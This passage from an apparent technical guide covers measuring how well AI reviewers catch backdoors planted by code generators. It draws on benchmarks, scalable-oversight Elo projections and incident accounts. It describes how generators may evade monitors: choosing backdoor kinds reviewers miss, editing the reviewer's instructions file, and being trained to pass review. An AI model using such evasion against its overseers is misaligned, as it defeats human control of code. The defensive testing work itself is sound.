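To save compute, Ryan and colleagues ran this yes-or-no test on the same 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages for every model. GPT-4.1 made no errors with eight of its ten combinations of prompt and settings. With each of the other two it scored 0.95, which corresponds to a single error on this sample. However, a model that catches only 74% of such malicious packages would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. Similarly, a run with no false alarms among the 93 harmless packages is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Running more prompts on the same 103 packages doesn't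 narrow these ranges much.

The harmless packages were also unusually short. Ryan and colleagues began with 9,127, half of which had more than 288 lines. They set aside those under 20 lines and kept the shortest 3,700 of the rest, so the longest had 260 lines. They wanted packages closer in size to the malicious ones, which had a median of 36 lines, and short enough to fit within the models' limits. A longer program gives a reviewer more opportunities to raise a false alarm, so the false alarm rate on ordinary packages may be higher. Ryan and colleagues also acknowledge that the malicious packages may have been in GPT-4.1's training data, which couldn't be true of a newly generated backdoor.

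The prompt made a large difference. The average F1 was 0.65 with a plain question, 0.75 with instructions to explore several lines of reasoning, and 0.21 with worked examples added to the prompt. With the examples, every model except GPT-4.1 scored between 0.14 and 0.22, close to the 0.18 that a model would have scored by flagging all 103 packages. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and settings that was tested, and an owner who changes any of them needs to run the test again.

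In a second test, the models had to identify what made a package malicious, choosing from 47 indicators such as running a shell command or sending files to an outside address. The average F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.34, and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.99 to 0.44. Ryan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models often react to surface features without understanding the code.

That is only part of the explanation, because there are many more ways to be wrong about 47 indicators than about one yes-or-no question. Ryan and colleagues checked 100 of one Llama model's explanations and found 83 correct. Some of the mistakes still support their reading. The model treated email addresses from a privacy-focused provider as a sign of malice and flagged a standard label that only meant the package ran on Windows. A reviewer that relies on such clues may do well on packages from criminals but badly on code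 from the owner's generator, because that code has no suspicious email address.

The results for individual indicators are more useful to someone looking for backdoors. On average, the models scored 0.52 at recognising shell commands. They scored only 0.11 at recognising code that runs under a particular condition, which is how a backdoor works, and 0.05 at recognising code that runs as soon as another program loads the package. A model could still flag such a package because of something more obvious elsewhere in it, but a careful author would leave that out.

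### Backdoors in compiled programs

A reviewer may need to check compiled code, because some software reaches its users only as machine code and because Thompson's altered compiler would put the backdoor in the compiled program while leaving the source clean. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) built a test of this at the software company Quesma, called BinaryAudit, and described it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors to four open-source network programs, compiled them and removed the function names. They gave AI agents the compiled files and tools that translate machine code back into something like source code. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether the file contained a backdoor and where the responsible function began.

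The backdoors would be fairly obvious to a skilled human analyst. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. The models wrongly flagged clean files 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro claimed, with a detailed explanation, that one server would run any command a user typed into a certain option, but the server's source code treats that option as a number and never runs it.

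In the later ranking on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview finds 49% of the backdoors, a rate no model exceeds, but it also flags 17% of clean files. GPT-5.2-Codex finds 46% at its highest reasoning setting and flags no clean files, so it is the better choice for most purposes. Without that setting, it finds 9%. The ranking covers models up to GPT-5.4, and stronger models released later in 2026 might do much better.

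Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* shows that Claude Opus 4.6's results varied widely between tasks, despite its 49% average. The model had about three attempts at each of 19 detection tasks. It solved four of them every time and six of them never, although one of those six took less than a minute and cost nothing, so the test had probably failed. On the eight clean files, the model raised false alarms in about a quarter of its attempts. Nearly all of them were on two copies of the same program, and it was right every time about five of the other six files.

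Although the average is 49%, some kinds of backdoor are nearly certain to get through and others are nearly certain to be caught. An author who knows which kinds the reviewer never finds will choose one of those. A tester should therefore run the reviewer on each planted backdoor several times and record the results for each one separately.

Reading the reviewer's working notes after a miss also helps, because they can show what needs to change. Grabowski and colleagues added a seven-line backdoor to dnsmasq, a program that gives network addresses to devices. The backdoor ran the contents of an undocumented field in an incoming message as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran a command, but decided this was probably a normal feature without checking where the command came from. It needed a stricter rule about what it could dismiss, whereas a reviewer that never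 opened the file would need more time or a better map of the code.

### Successes without a rate

*A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (Imankulov, 2026) describes how a recruiter sent the software developer Roman Imankulov a code repository in June 2026 and asked him to look into a problem with its outside packages. Imankulov was suspicious, so he copied the repository to a disposable server and had an AI agent review it with read-only tools. Within seconds, the agent flagged a backdoor in a file of about 250 lines disguised as a set of tests. The file assembled a web address from fragments and ran whatever the server at that address sent back. Installing the project's packages, as the recruiter wanted, would have triggered the backdoor.

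This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can catch a real attack, and that it can do so safely when it isn't allowed to run anything. It doesn't show how often reviewers succeed, because people write about the backdoors they found. Someone who installed a repository after their agent missed a backdoor in it wouldn't find out until much later, if ever. Imankulov also suspected the repository beforehand, so an alarm about it was far more believable than one about a routine change would be.

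*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives a fuller account of the attack on Datadog that hid a command in a file name. In February 2026, the attacker, which claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, opened two malicious pull requests in one of the company's public repositories, and BewAIre flagged both. The first alert came within seconds. But Datadog's automated build ran the attacker's first command 17 seconds after the first pull request opened, and the second command 15 seconds after the second pull request opened. The first command failed. The second worked and let the attacker add a harmless commit on a separate branch. Other restrictions kept the attacker away from the main code and from any important passwords.

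A test that only counts detections would record two successes here. The owner also needs to know whether the alarm came before the code first ran, which a test can measure by noting the time of each event.

### How rare malicious code changes the meaning of an alarm

Once a test has produced a recall and a false-positive rate, the owner can work out how many alarms will be real:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

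The numerator is the share of all changes that are malicious and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all changes that are harmless and flagged.

If one change in 100,000 is malicious, even an excellent reviewer, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%, would raise mostly false alarms. Among 100,000 changes, it would flag on average 0.9 malicious ones and about 30 harmless ones (0.03% of 99,999). That is about 33 false alarms for each true one, or a precision of 2.9%.

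The next table gives precision at other base rates for this reviewer and for one with the same recall but a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Malicious share of the code | Precision at 0.03% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 malicious to 10 harmless (the mix in Ryan and colleagues' collection) | 99.7% | 90% |
| 1 malicious to 73 harmless (their estimate for PyPI) | 98% | 55% |
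| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.9% | 0.09% |

Both reviewers look usable at the 10-to-1 mix. The difference between them matters only when malicious code is rare, and a test with 93 harmless packages is too small to distinguish them.

The second row uses a rough estimate. Ryan and colleagues compared the 717,280 packages on PyPI with a public archive of more than 10,000 malicious ones. The archive keeps packages after the registry has removed them, so the proportion of packages on PyPI today that are malicious is probably lower than this ratio. Anyone can publish on PyPI, including criminals, while changes to a company's codebase come mainly from its own staff and code generator. The PyPI ratio is therefore a poor guide to the company's base rate.

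Nobody knows the base rate for a company's own generator. The rates that Souly and colleagues measured came from hacking exercises and don't apply to everyday programming. Malicious changes may also not arrive at a steady pace. The base rate could be zero for years if the generator has no harmful aim, but if training gave it a harmful aim, many of its changes could be malicious. An owner can try several base rates in the formula, and should raise the estimate for all of a generator's code after confirming one backdoor in it.

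The formula also shows why Imankulov could take his agent's warning so seriously. If he thought there was a 50% chance that the repository was malicious, a warning from a reviewer with 90% recall and 1% false positives would have raised that to about 99%. If only one routine change in 100,000 is malicious, the same warning about a routine change would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

Published reports use the term "false-positive rate" for both the share of reported findings that are wrong and the share of harmless code that is flagged. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% when it searched its products with Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the systems it was searching. The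 figure probably means that 30% of the reported vulnerabilities were wrong, which is a precision of 70%. If the models had instead flagged 30% of all harmless code, the engineers would have had far more false alarms than real findings. An owner should therefore ask which sense a supplier means before using its figure in the formula.

### Checking BewAIre's published figures

For the first version of BewAIre, Lamb and colleagues reported accuracy above 99.3%, balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.03% on a test set of "hundreds" of pull requests. They didn't report overall recall, but it follows from the other figures.

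Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It can be misleading when most of the items are harmless, since a reviewer that approves everything in a test set with 5% malicious changes is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving malicious and harmless items equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

With a balanced accuracy of 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%, recall is 2 × 93.5% − 99.97%, or about 87%, so the reviewer missed roughly one malicious change in eight. Recall could be somewhat higher, because the published balanced accuracy is "above" 93.5%. The overall accuracy is consistent with this recall if about 5% of the test set was malicious.

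Lamb and colleagues also reported that BewAIre detected every malicious commit from a set of known attacks on packages in npm, the public registry for JavaScript. Its misses must therefore have been among the other malicious changes in the test set, which included attacks that the team wrote by hand or with language models to be hard to detect. Those attacks are more relevant to someone worried about a code generator.

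The false-positive rate of 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000, is harder to accept as a test result. If a test set has 500 harmless changes, one false alarm gives a rate of 0.2%, and the only lower result possible is zero. Even a result of zero wouldn't establish that the rate is below 0.03%, because a tester needs about 10,000 harmless changes without a false alarm to be 95% confident of that.

The false-positive rate of 0.03% may come from live use. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, and BewAIre ran on them in the background for several months while security staff checked each alarm. That is enough data to measure such a low rate, which would mean about three false alarms a week. But live use can't measure recall, because nobody checks the changes that the reviewer passes. The implied recall of about 87% hardly depends on the source of the false-positive rate, since a rate of 1% on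 the test set would imply a recall of 88%.

An early prototype of Datadog's reviewer had a false-positive rate above 10%. The team brought the rate down over six months, partly by listing known false alarms in the reviewer's instructions and adding new ones to the data set. This is a sensible way to build a product, but if a team tunes a reviewer on the same examples it later uses for scoring, the reviewer will score better on them than on new code. The remedy is to set aside some examples for scoring only and replace them once the team has seen the results.

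Doutre and colleagues reported newer figures after Datadog added the second, investigating stage. On 690 test diffs, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, and false positives fell from 17 to 0. These accuracies imply 18 errors before the change and one after, so the reviewer must have missed one attack each time.

Even if all 690 diffs had been harmless, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.4%, or about 40 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume. For whole packages, Doutre and colleagues reported that BewAIre detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious ones and had a low false-positive rate, but they didn't say what that rate was. Without it, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of its package alarms is real.

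An owner can measure the reviewer's false alarm rate on harmless changes from the project's own history, which are easy to get. Even with 10,000 changes, people only have to read the ones the reviewer flags. Measuring recall, the share of backdoors the reviewer catches, requires planted backdoors. These take more work to make, and a small number gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds 90 of 100, its true recall on backdoors of that sort is probably between 82% and 95%. Recall may be much lower on code from a more capable generator, so that code needs separate tests.

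### When a warning is worth making

A person has to look into every alarm, so the owner must decide how sure the reviewer should be before it raises one. Trębacz and colleagues gave a formula for the value of a comment from OpenAI's code reviewer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right. The cost saved is what the fault would have cost if nobody had caught it. Someone has to check the comment whether it is right or wrong, and a wrong comment does further damage, for instance by making engineers less willing to read the next one. A comment is worth making if its value is above zero, which happens when:

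P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and that a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15 minutes. For an ordinary bug that would lose the company two hours of work, the reviewer should comment only if the probability of a bug is at least 22%. For a backdoor that would lose the company 10,000 hours, it should comment if the probability is above 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

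By this calculation, an alarm with a precision of 3% is well worth having for sabotage, though it would be a nuisance for ordinary bugs. If one change in 100,000 were malicious, Datadog would see about five malicious changes a year at its volume. A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 0.03% would raise three false alarms a week, which a security team could investigate in an afternoon. Whether a team can keep up depends more on the number of alarms per week than on their precision.

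OpenAI tuned its reviewer for everyday bugs. Trębacz and colleagues argued that people switch off a defence that is slow or noisy, and that it then protects nothing. They therefore put precision first and tried to raise recall only where this didn't add noise. This is a reasonable choice for a tool that comments on every engineer's work. But a reviewer with the same setting might leave out a line that it rates as 5% likely to be a backdoor, and the owner would never learn of that estimate.

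The same team makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses while training code-generating models. No engineer has to read the alarms from those checks, so the team accepts more false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. A sabotage check shares features with both kinds of check. People must read its alarms, which limits how many it can raise, but missing one act of sabotage can do far more harm than missing a bug.

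One solution is to run two reviews with different settings. The first looks for ordinary faults and sends the engineer who made the change only those it is fairly sure of. The second looks only for planted code, has a much lower threshold for raising an alarm, and reports to a security team that expects most of its alarms to be false. Engineers don't see these false alarms, so they don't learn to ignore the ordinary review.

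Users of OpenAI's reviewer can ask for only the most critical and certain problems, or for as many findings as possible, and they can put these instructions in a file in the codebase. A code generator that can edit the file can make its own reviewer less sensitive. If the reviewer is meant to catch sabotage, the owner should keep the instructions somewhere the generator can't change them.

### Choosing the alarm level

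Many reviewers can give a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the owner chooses the score that triggers an alarm. In Lohrbeer's experiment, backdoored code got higher scores than honest code on average, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them cleanly. When he gave the reviewer a checklist and asked it to reason step by step, its scores went up and it raised more false alarms. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to choose the cut-off again, because the same score may now indicate a different level of suspicion.

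Suppose a company with 10,000 changes a week tests its reviewer at three cut-offs and gets these invented results, with half an hour to investigate each alarm:

| Raise an alarm at a score of | Planted backdoors caught | Harmless changes flagged | False alarms a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 60% | 0.03% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 or more | 80% | 0.3% | 30 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 90% | 3% | 300 | 150 |

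If five malicious changes arrive each year, lowering the cut-off from 9 to 7 catches an average of one more a year. It also adds 27 investigations a week, or about 700 hours of work a year. Lowering the cut-off again to 5 catches one more every two years and adds another 7,000 hours a year, which is 14,000 hours for each extra backdoor caught. The first step is worth taking if a backdoor would do more than 700 hours' worth of damage, as most would. The second makes sense only for software where the damage could be enormous, and only if the investigators stay careful while reading 300 alarms a week, nearly all false.

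This burden is smaller if a second model checks the alarms before people do, as in Datadog's system. The reviewer can then use the lowest cut-off without sending every alarm to a person. But the second model will also clear some real backdoors, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it mistook a command planted in dnsmasq for a normal feature. The tester therefore has to measure recall over the whole process, by counting the planted backdoors that reach a person.

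## Reviewing code from a more capable generator

A reviewer's recall may fall when a company switches to a more capable code generator. Estimating the drop requires varying the capability of both the generator and the reviewer and comparing recall.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had each of 14 language models hide backdoors from the others and look for the backdoors the others had hidden. It then projected what would happen if the generator were much more capable than the reviewer.

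### The Backdoor Code game

The experiment used 225 short Python programs from APPS, a public collection of programming problems, all at competition level. The generator received a problem and a correct solution to it, and worked in three stages:

1. It listed five ideas for a backdoor.
2. It chose the most promising idea and altered the solution accordingly.
3. It named an input that would trigger the backdoor.

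A backdoor succeeded only if it met three conditions:

- The altered program still passed the problem's original tests, which the generator couldn't see.
- The program gave a wrong output on the trigger that the generator had named.
- The reviewer did not flag the program.

Many attempts failed one of the first two conditions, so the generator had up to five tries at each program. If none met both conditions, the reviewer won by default. Otherwise, Engels and colleagues removed the comments from the program, asked the reviewer five separate times whether it contained a backdoor, and took the majority answer as the verdict.

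This scoring doesn't account for false alarms. The reviewer saw only programs with a working backdoor, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have won every game. A good score may therefore reflect general suspicion as much as skill, and the results don't show how many programs without backdoors the same reviewer would have flagged.

The majority rule also affects how often the reviewer reports a backdoor. Suppose a reviewer notices a certain backdoor in 40% of its readings, and the readings are independent. With five readings, it will report the backdoor 32% of the time by majority vote. If one alarm were enough, it would report the backdoor 92% of the time, but it would also raise more false alarms.

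The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. All of them are far behind current models. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the backdoors were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can spread across several files or depend on how a program interacts with others. Still, the models had trouble detecting the hardest backdoors. Only three of the reviewers caught one that ChatGPT-4o wrote, which made the program mishandle a single rare case.

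### Separate ratings for hiding and finding

Engels and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to compare players. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. If the gap is the generator's rating minus the reviewer's, then:

P(reviewer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

| Gap | Reviewer wins |
|---|---|
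| −400 (reviewer ahead) | 91% |
| −200 | 76% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Engels and colleagues gave every model in the game two ratings, one for hiding backdoors and one for finding them, and chose the values that best predicted the results of all the pairings. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

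Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Llama 3.2 3B's general rating was 1103 and ChatGPT-4o's was 1377. These ratings are only a rough guide to capability, partly because people also vote for answers whose style they like.

A general gap of 400 points therefore doesn't mean that the reviewer wins 9% of the time. That figure applies to a gap of 400 in the game itself, between the generator's hiding rating and the reviewer's finding rating. To connect the two scales, Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's game rating depends on its general rating, *g*, in three stages:

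- Below some level *g*₁, the model can't play properly and its game rating stays at a minimum.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its game rating rises by a fixed amount, the *slope*, for each point of *g*.
- Above *g*₂, more general capability doesn't help and the game rating stays at a maximum.

The data don't always show all three stages, so Engels and colleagues compared simpler and more complicated versions of the curve. They used a standard statistical criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises each extra parameter.

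In Backdoor Code, the ratings for hiding and finding backdoors both rose with general capability. The rating for finding started higher, so the game favoured reviewers at first, but the rating for hiding rose faster. Backdoor Code was the only one of the study's four games in which greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The other three were a party game about deception, a debate in front of a judge, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

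As an invented example of a steeper line for hiding, suppose a model with a general rating of 1100 has a finding rating of 1200 and a hiding rating of 1000. For every 100-point increase in general rating, the finding rating rises by 30 points and the hiding rating by 120.

| Reviewer's general rating | Generator's general rating | Reviewer's finding rating | Generator's hiding rating | Reviewer wins |
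|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1100 | 1200 | 1000 | 76% |
| 1300 | 1300 | 1260 | 1240 | 53% |
| 1500 | 1500 | 1320 | 1480 | 28% |
| 1100 | 1500 | 1200 | 1480 | 17% |
| 1300 | 1700 | 1260 | 1720 | 7% |

With these slopes, a reviewer as capable as the generator does worse as both improve. With a general gap of 400 points, the reviewer's chance of success falls from 17% to 7% when both models become 200 points more capable. If real models behave like this, a company that measures recall on an older pair of models will overestimate recall for a newer pair with the same gap.

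### Why the projection is so much worse than the results

Engels and colleagues projected that oversight in Backdoor Code would succeed 10.0% of the time at a general gap of 400. Their projections for the other games were 9.4% for the simulated escape, 13.5% for the deception game and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The 10.0% figure seems to conflict with the game results. Even the strongest generators succeeded barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest reviewers. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer.

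One reason for the difference is that the projection goes well beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, so no generator was 400 points ahead of its reviewer. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines past that range and assumed that neither would flatten.

The other reason is that the reviewer wins whenever the generator fails to produce a working backdoor. Suppose two generators each try to plant a backdoor in 100 programs:

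| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Working backdoors | 20 | 50 |
| Working backdoors that the reviewer misses | 12 | 30 |
| Reviewer's recall on working backdoors | 40% | 40% |
| Games that the reviewer wins | 88% | 70% |

The stronger generator's hiding rating would be about 200 points higher because more of its backdoors work, even though it hides them no better. Its rating would stop rising this way once every backdoor worked. The generator would then win 60% of its games and the reviewer 40%, and making the generator more capable without improving its hiding would not change that split. The reviewer's share would fall to 10% only if the generator got better at hiding backdoors or the reviewer were one that missed nearly all of them.

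Even the best generator in the experiment produced a working backdoor for only about half of the 225 programs. If it beat the weakest reviewers in about half of its games, they must have missed nearly all of its working backdoors and won the other games only because it failed so often. Coding agents can now run a program and read a project's tests while they work, so a current generator would probably fail much less often.

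The finding that stronger models don't hide backdoors better is also based on few generators more capable than the reviewer. Engels and colleagues used a single reviewer, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had a general rating of 1310. Only two of the 14 models had higher ratings, by 46 and 67 points. The result is evidence that skill at hiding backdoors did not rise quickly with general capability among those models, but it doesn't show that a reviewer could detect backdoors written by a generator rated 400 points higher.

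The measured results are mildly reassuring about small capability gaps between fairly weak models. The projected 10% detection rate is a reason to test larger gaps, but it should not be used as a measured rate in a risk calculation.

### Having each checked model check the next

If a new generator is too capable for a trusted reviewer to check directly, a company could try to check it in stages. The trusted reviewer would check a somewhat more capable model, which would then check a more capable one, and so on up to the new generator. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The capability gap at each step is smaller than in a direct check, but every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

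The calculation is simplest if both slopes are 1, meaning that each point of general rating adds one point to a model's hiding rating and one to its finding rating. Suppose that the new generator is 400 points above the trusted reviewer in general rating and that the intermediate models are evenly spaced. Let *D* be the game gap in a direct check, which is the new generator's hiding rating minus the trusted reviewer's finding rating. With *n* steps, the game gap at each step is:

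*D* − 400 + 400/*n*

A direct check across a gap of *D* = 400 succeeds 9% of the time. Adding one intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200, each of which succeeds 24% of the time. Both steps succeed together only 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), so the intermediate model lowers the chance of success.

When *D* is 0, a direct check succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the reviewer is 200 points ahead at each step and succeeds at each one 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 58% of the time, so the intermediate model helps in this case.

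| Game gap in a direct check (*D*) | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| −400 | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Whether an intermediate model helps depends on how a generator would fare against a reviewer of equal general capability. When *D* is 400, the two would be evenly matched, so the intermediate model is more likely than not to beat the trusted reviewer, and the new generator to beat the intermediate model. When *D* is 0, the generator would be 400 points behind. The trusted reviewer can then check the intermediate model fairly easily, and gains a much stronger reviewer for the next step. At these slopes and this general gap, two steps are better than one if *D* is below about 226.

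Engels and colleagues also calculated the best number of steps at the extremes. If finding is far easier than hiding, it approaches one for every 174 points of general gap. If hiding is far easier, a direct check is best. In Backdoor Code, where reviewers start ahead but generators gain more from capability, they found that two steps were best only over a limited range of gaps. Intermediate models stopped helping beyond that range, although a company would most want their help when the gap is widest.

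This calculation is also hard to apply to code review because it assumes that each successful check produces a model that can be trusted to do the next one. If the trusted reviewer catches the intermediate model planting a backdoor, the company has a good reason not to use that model as a reviewer. If the reviewer finds nothing, the intermediate model may be honest or may have hidden its backdoor well. Catching malicious code in one program is therefore different from establishing that a model will report honestly on another model's code.

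Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and warned that mistakes at one step could affect the next. For example, an intermediate model might learn from the trusted reviewer's verdicts and pick up its blind spots. The chance that the whole chain succeeds would then differ from the product of each step's chance of success.

The chain also has to work for every new generator. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it has never failed after *k* generators is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% chance of failure and a new generator every six months, this chance falls below one half at the seventh generator. Engels and colleagues used this formula to study the permanent loss of control over an AI system, where a single failure is final. In most codebases, a failure does less damage if engineers discover the backdoor, because they can then remove it.

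### Backdoors from a newer model

More recently, *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) tested one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, on a set of backdoors written by older models and another written by Sonnet 5 itself. The reviewer read each problem and a program without comments, then gave the program a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

The main measure was the chance that the reviewer gave a randomly chosen backdoored program a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. It was 0.944 for the older models' backdoors and 0.755 for Sonnet 5's. Who wrote the honest programs made little difference. When Sonnet 5's honest solutions replaced those written by people, the figure for the older models' backdoors rose from 0.944 to 0.966, a change small enough to be noise.

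Many of the newer model's backdoors didn't work, so the drop to 0.755 overstates how much harder it is to catch. A check eliminated 40 of its backdoors, compared with 14 of the older models' 99. In 34 of the 40, the problem's rules didn't allow any of the triggers as inputs, and the other 6 gave the correct output when triggered. The reviewer had little reason to flag these programs, but each one counted as a miss.

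On the 54 problems where both backdoors worked, the measure was 0.958 for the older models and 0.904 for Sonnet 5. With the alarm level set to flag 2% of human-written solutions, the reviewer caught 78% of the older models' backdoors and 61% of Sonnet 5's. The difference was about nine programs, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 32 percentage points. With the alarm level set to flag 5% of human-written solutions, the difference was only 8 points, which could easily be chance.

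Backdoors that don't work can distort a comparison of generators in either direction. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, they counted as wins for the reviewer, which made the generators look less dangerous. In an unchecked test set, they count as misses, which makes the generator look better at hiding backdoors. Before comparing two generators, a tester should confirm that each backdoor responds to an input the program could actually receive, and should report the share of backdoors that work separately from the share the reviewer catches.

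Sonnet 5 may also have been too lenient towards its own code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model that had written none of the backdoors, scored 0.850 on the older models' backdoors and 0.822 on Sonnet 5's. This gap was smaller than when Sonnet 5 was the reviewer, which fits that explanation.

| Reviewer | Backdoors by older models | Backdoors by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.958 | 0.904 |
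| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.850 | 0.822 |

In this test, switching to a weaker reviewer lowered the score more than switching to a stronger generator. This favours using the most capable reviewer available, unless there is a particular reason to distrust it. Of the four combinations, Haiku 4.5 reviewing Sonnet 5's backdoors is the closest to a trusted but weaker reviewer checking a new generator, an arrangement that *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) also used. However, the capability gap between the two models is modest, and the programs were again short solutions to programming problems. A larger gap or codebase might give a very different result.

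### What a stronger model found in Firefox

Mozilla's work on Firefox suggests how much a weaker reviewer can miss in a large program. According to Mozilla's account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and fixed another 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

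If all 271 were already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it, Opus 4.6 had found 22 of the 293 vulnerabilities now known from the two searches, or 7.5%. However, that isn't a fair measure of its recall, because the searches were not alike:

- **Scope and time:** The Opus 4.6 search covered nearly 6,000 files in the programming language C++, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* (2026). It lasted two weeks, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. A longer or wider search might have found more.
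- **Method:** In the Mythos search, the model worked inside a system that built and ran test cases to confirm each suspected bug, as The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* describes. Some of the improvement may have come from that system.
- **Severity:** Firefox 150 fixed more than 40 vulnerabilities that had entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, but the official notice credited only three of them to Claude. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* took this as a sign that many of the 271 were less serious.

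Programmers had also changed Firefox between the two searches, so some of the flaws may have been new. But the difference is so large that Opus 4.6 probably missed many flaws in the first search.

Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found all of the flaws, though some had been in Firefox for decades. They had survived because nobody had looked closely enough in the right places. A weaker reviewer may therefore be able to partly make up for being less capable by searching for longer and testing more of its suspicions.

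The flaws were also accidental. A reviewer would probably find a smaller share of planted flaws, because a generator can choose the kinds the reviewer tends to miss.

### Estimating recall before the next generator arrives

A company can measure how quickly its reviewers fall behind its generators by testing several reviewers of different ages on the same set of backdoors. Its newest generator should write the backdoors and be allowed to run the code and the project's tests while doing so. Testers should then remove any backdoors that don't work. They should also set each reviewer's flagging threshold so that all the reviewers flag the same share of harmless changes. Otherwise, a weak reviewer that flags too many changes could look better than a strong one.

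Suppose the results are as follows, with invented figures:

| Reviewer | Recall on the newest generator's backdoors |
|---|---|
| One release older than the generator | 75% |
| Two releases older | 60% |
| Three releases older | 30% |

If the company uses the reviewer that is one release older than the generator, the reviewer's recall today is 75%. When the next generator arrives, that reviewer will be two releases behind, so the company should plan for a recall of about 60%. Recall could be lower if generators get better at hiding backdoors faster than reviewers get better at finding them, as happened in Backdoor Code. The company would have to replace the reviewer as well as the generator, or accept that more backdoors will get through until it has tested the new pair.

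## How code generators and reviewers adapt to each other

A reviewer's recall can change even if nobody modifies the reviewer, because AI systems and people respond to its verdicts. A developer may train the generator to produce code that passes review. A capable generator may infer what the reviewer looks for and write code accordingly. Outside attackers may learn which submissions the reviewer flags and try a different approach. Any of these can reduce the number of alarms without making the code safer.

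| What is adapting | What the reviewer's operator would see | A harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The generator, through training | Alarms drop when a new version arrives, but a second reviewer that had no part in the training finds as many faults as before | The second reviewer raises more false alarms on the new version's style |
| The generator, through its own reasoning | Its code changes with what people tell it about the review, or has more faults where review is light | Engineers also test lightly reviewed code less |
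| Outside attackers | Rejected submissions return in altered form, often from new accounts, until one passes | A newcomer is honestly trying to repair a rejected change |

If outsiders can buy the same reviewer that an operator uses, they can test their code against it in private. The operator would then see only the version that passes.

### Training that rewards passing review

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well, and some developers use a detector to assign the scores. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a system that trains a code generator this way to write more secure code. The training discourages faults that the detector recognises but does not penalise those it misses.

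A company can create the same pressure by accident. If it trains its next generator on merged pull requests that the current reviewer helped select, the training data will contain the faults the reviewer missed and few of those it caught. The new generator may then repeat the missed faults without any aim of escaping review.

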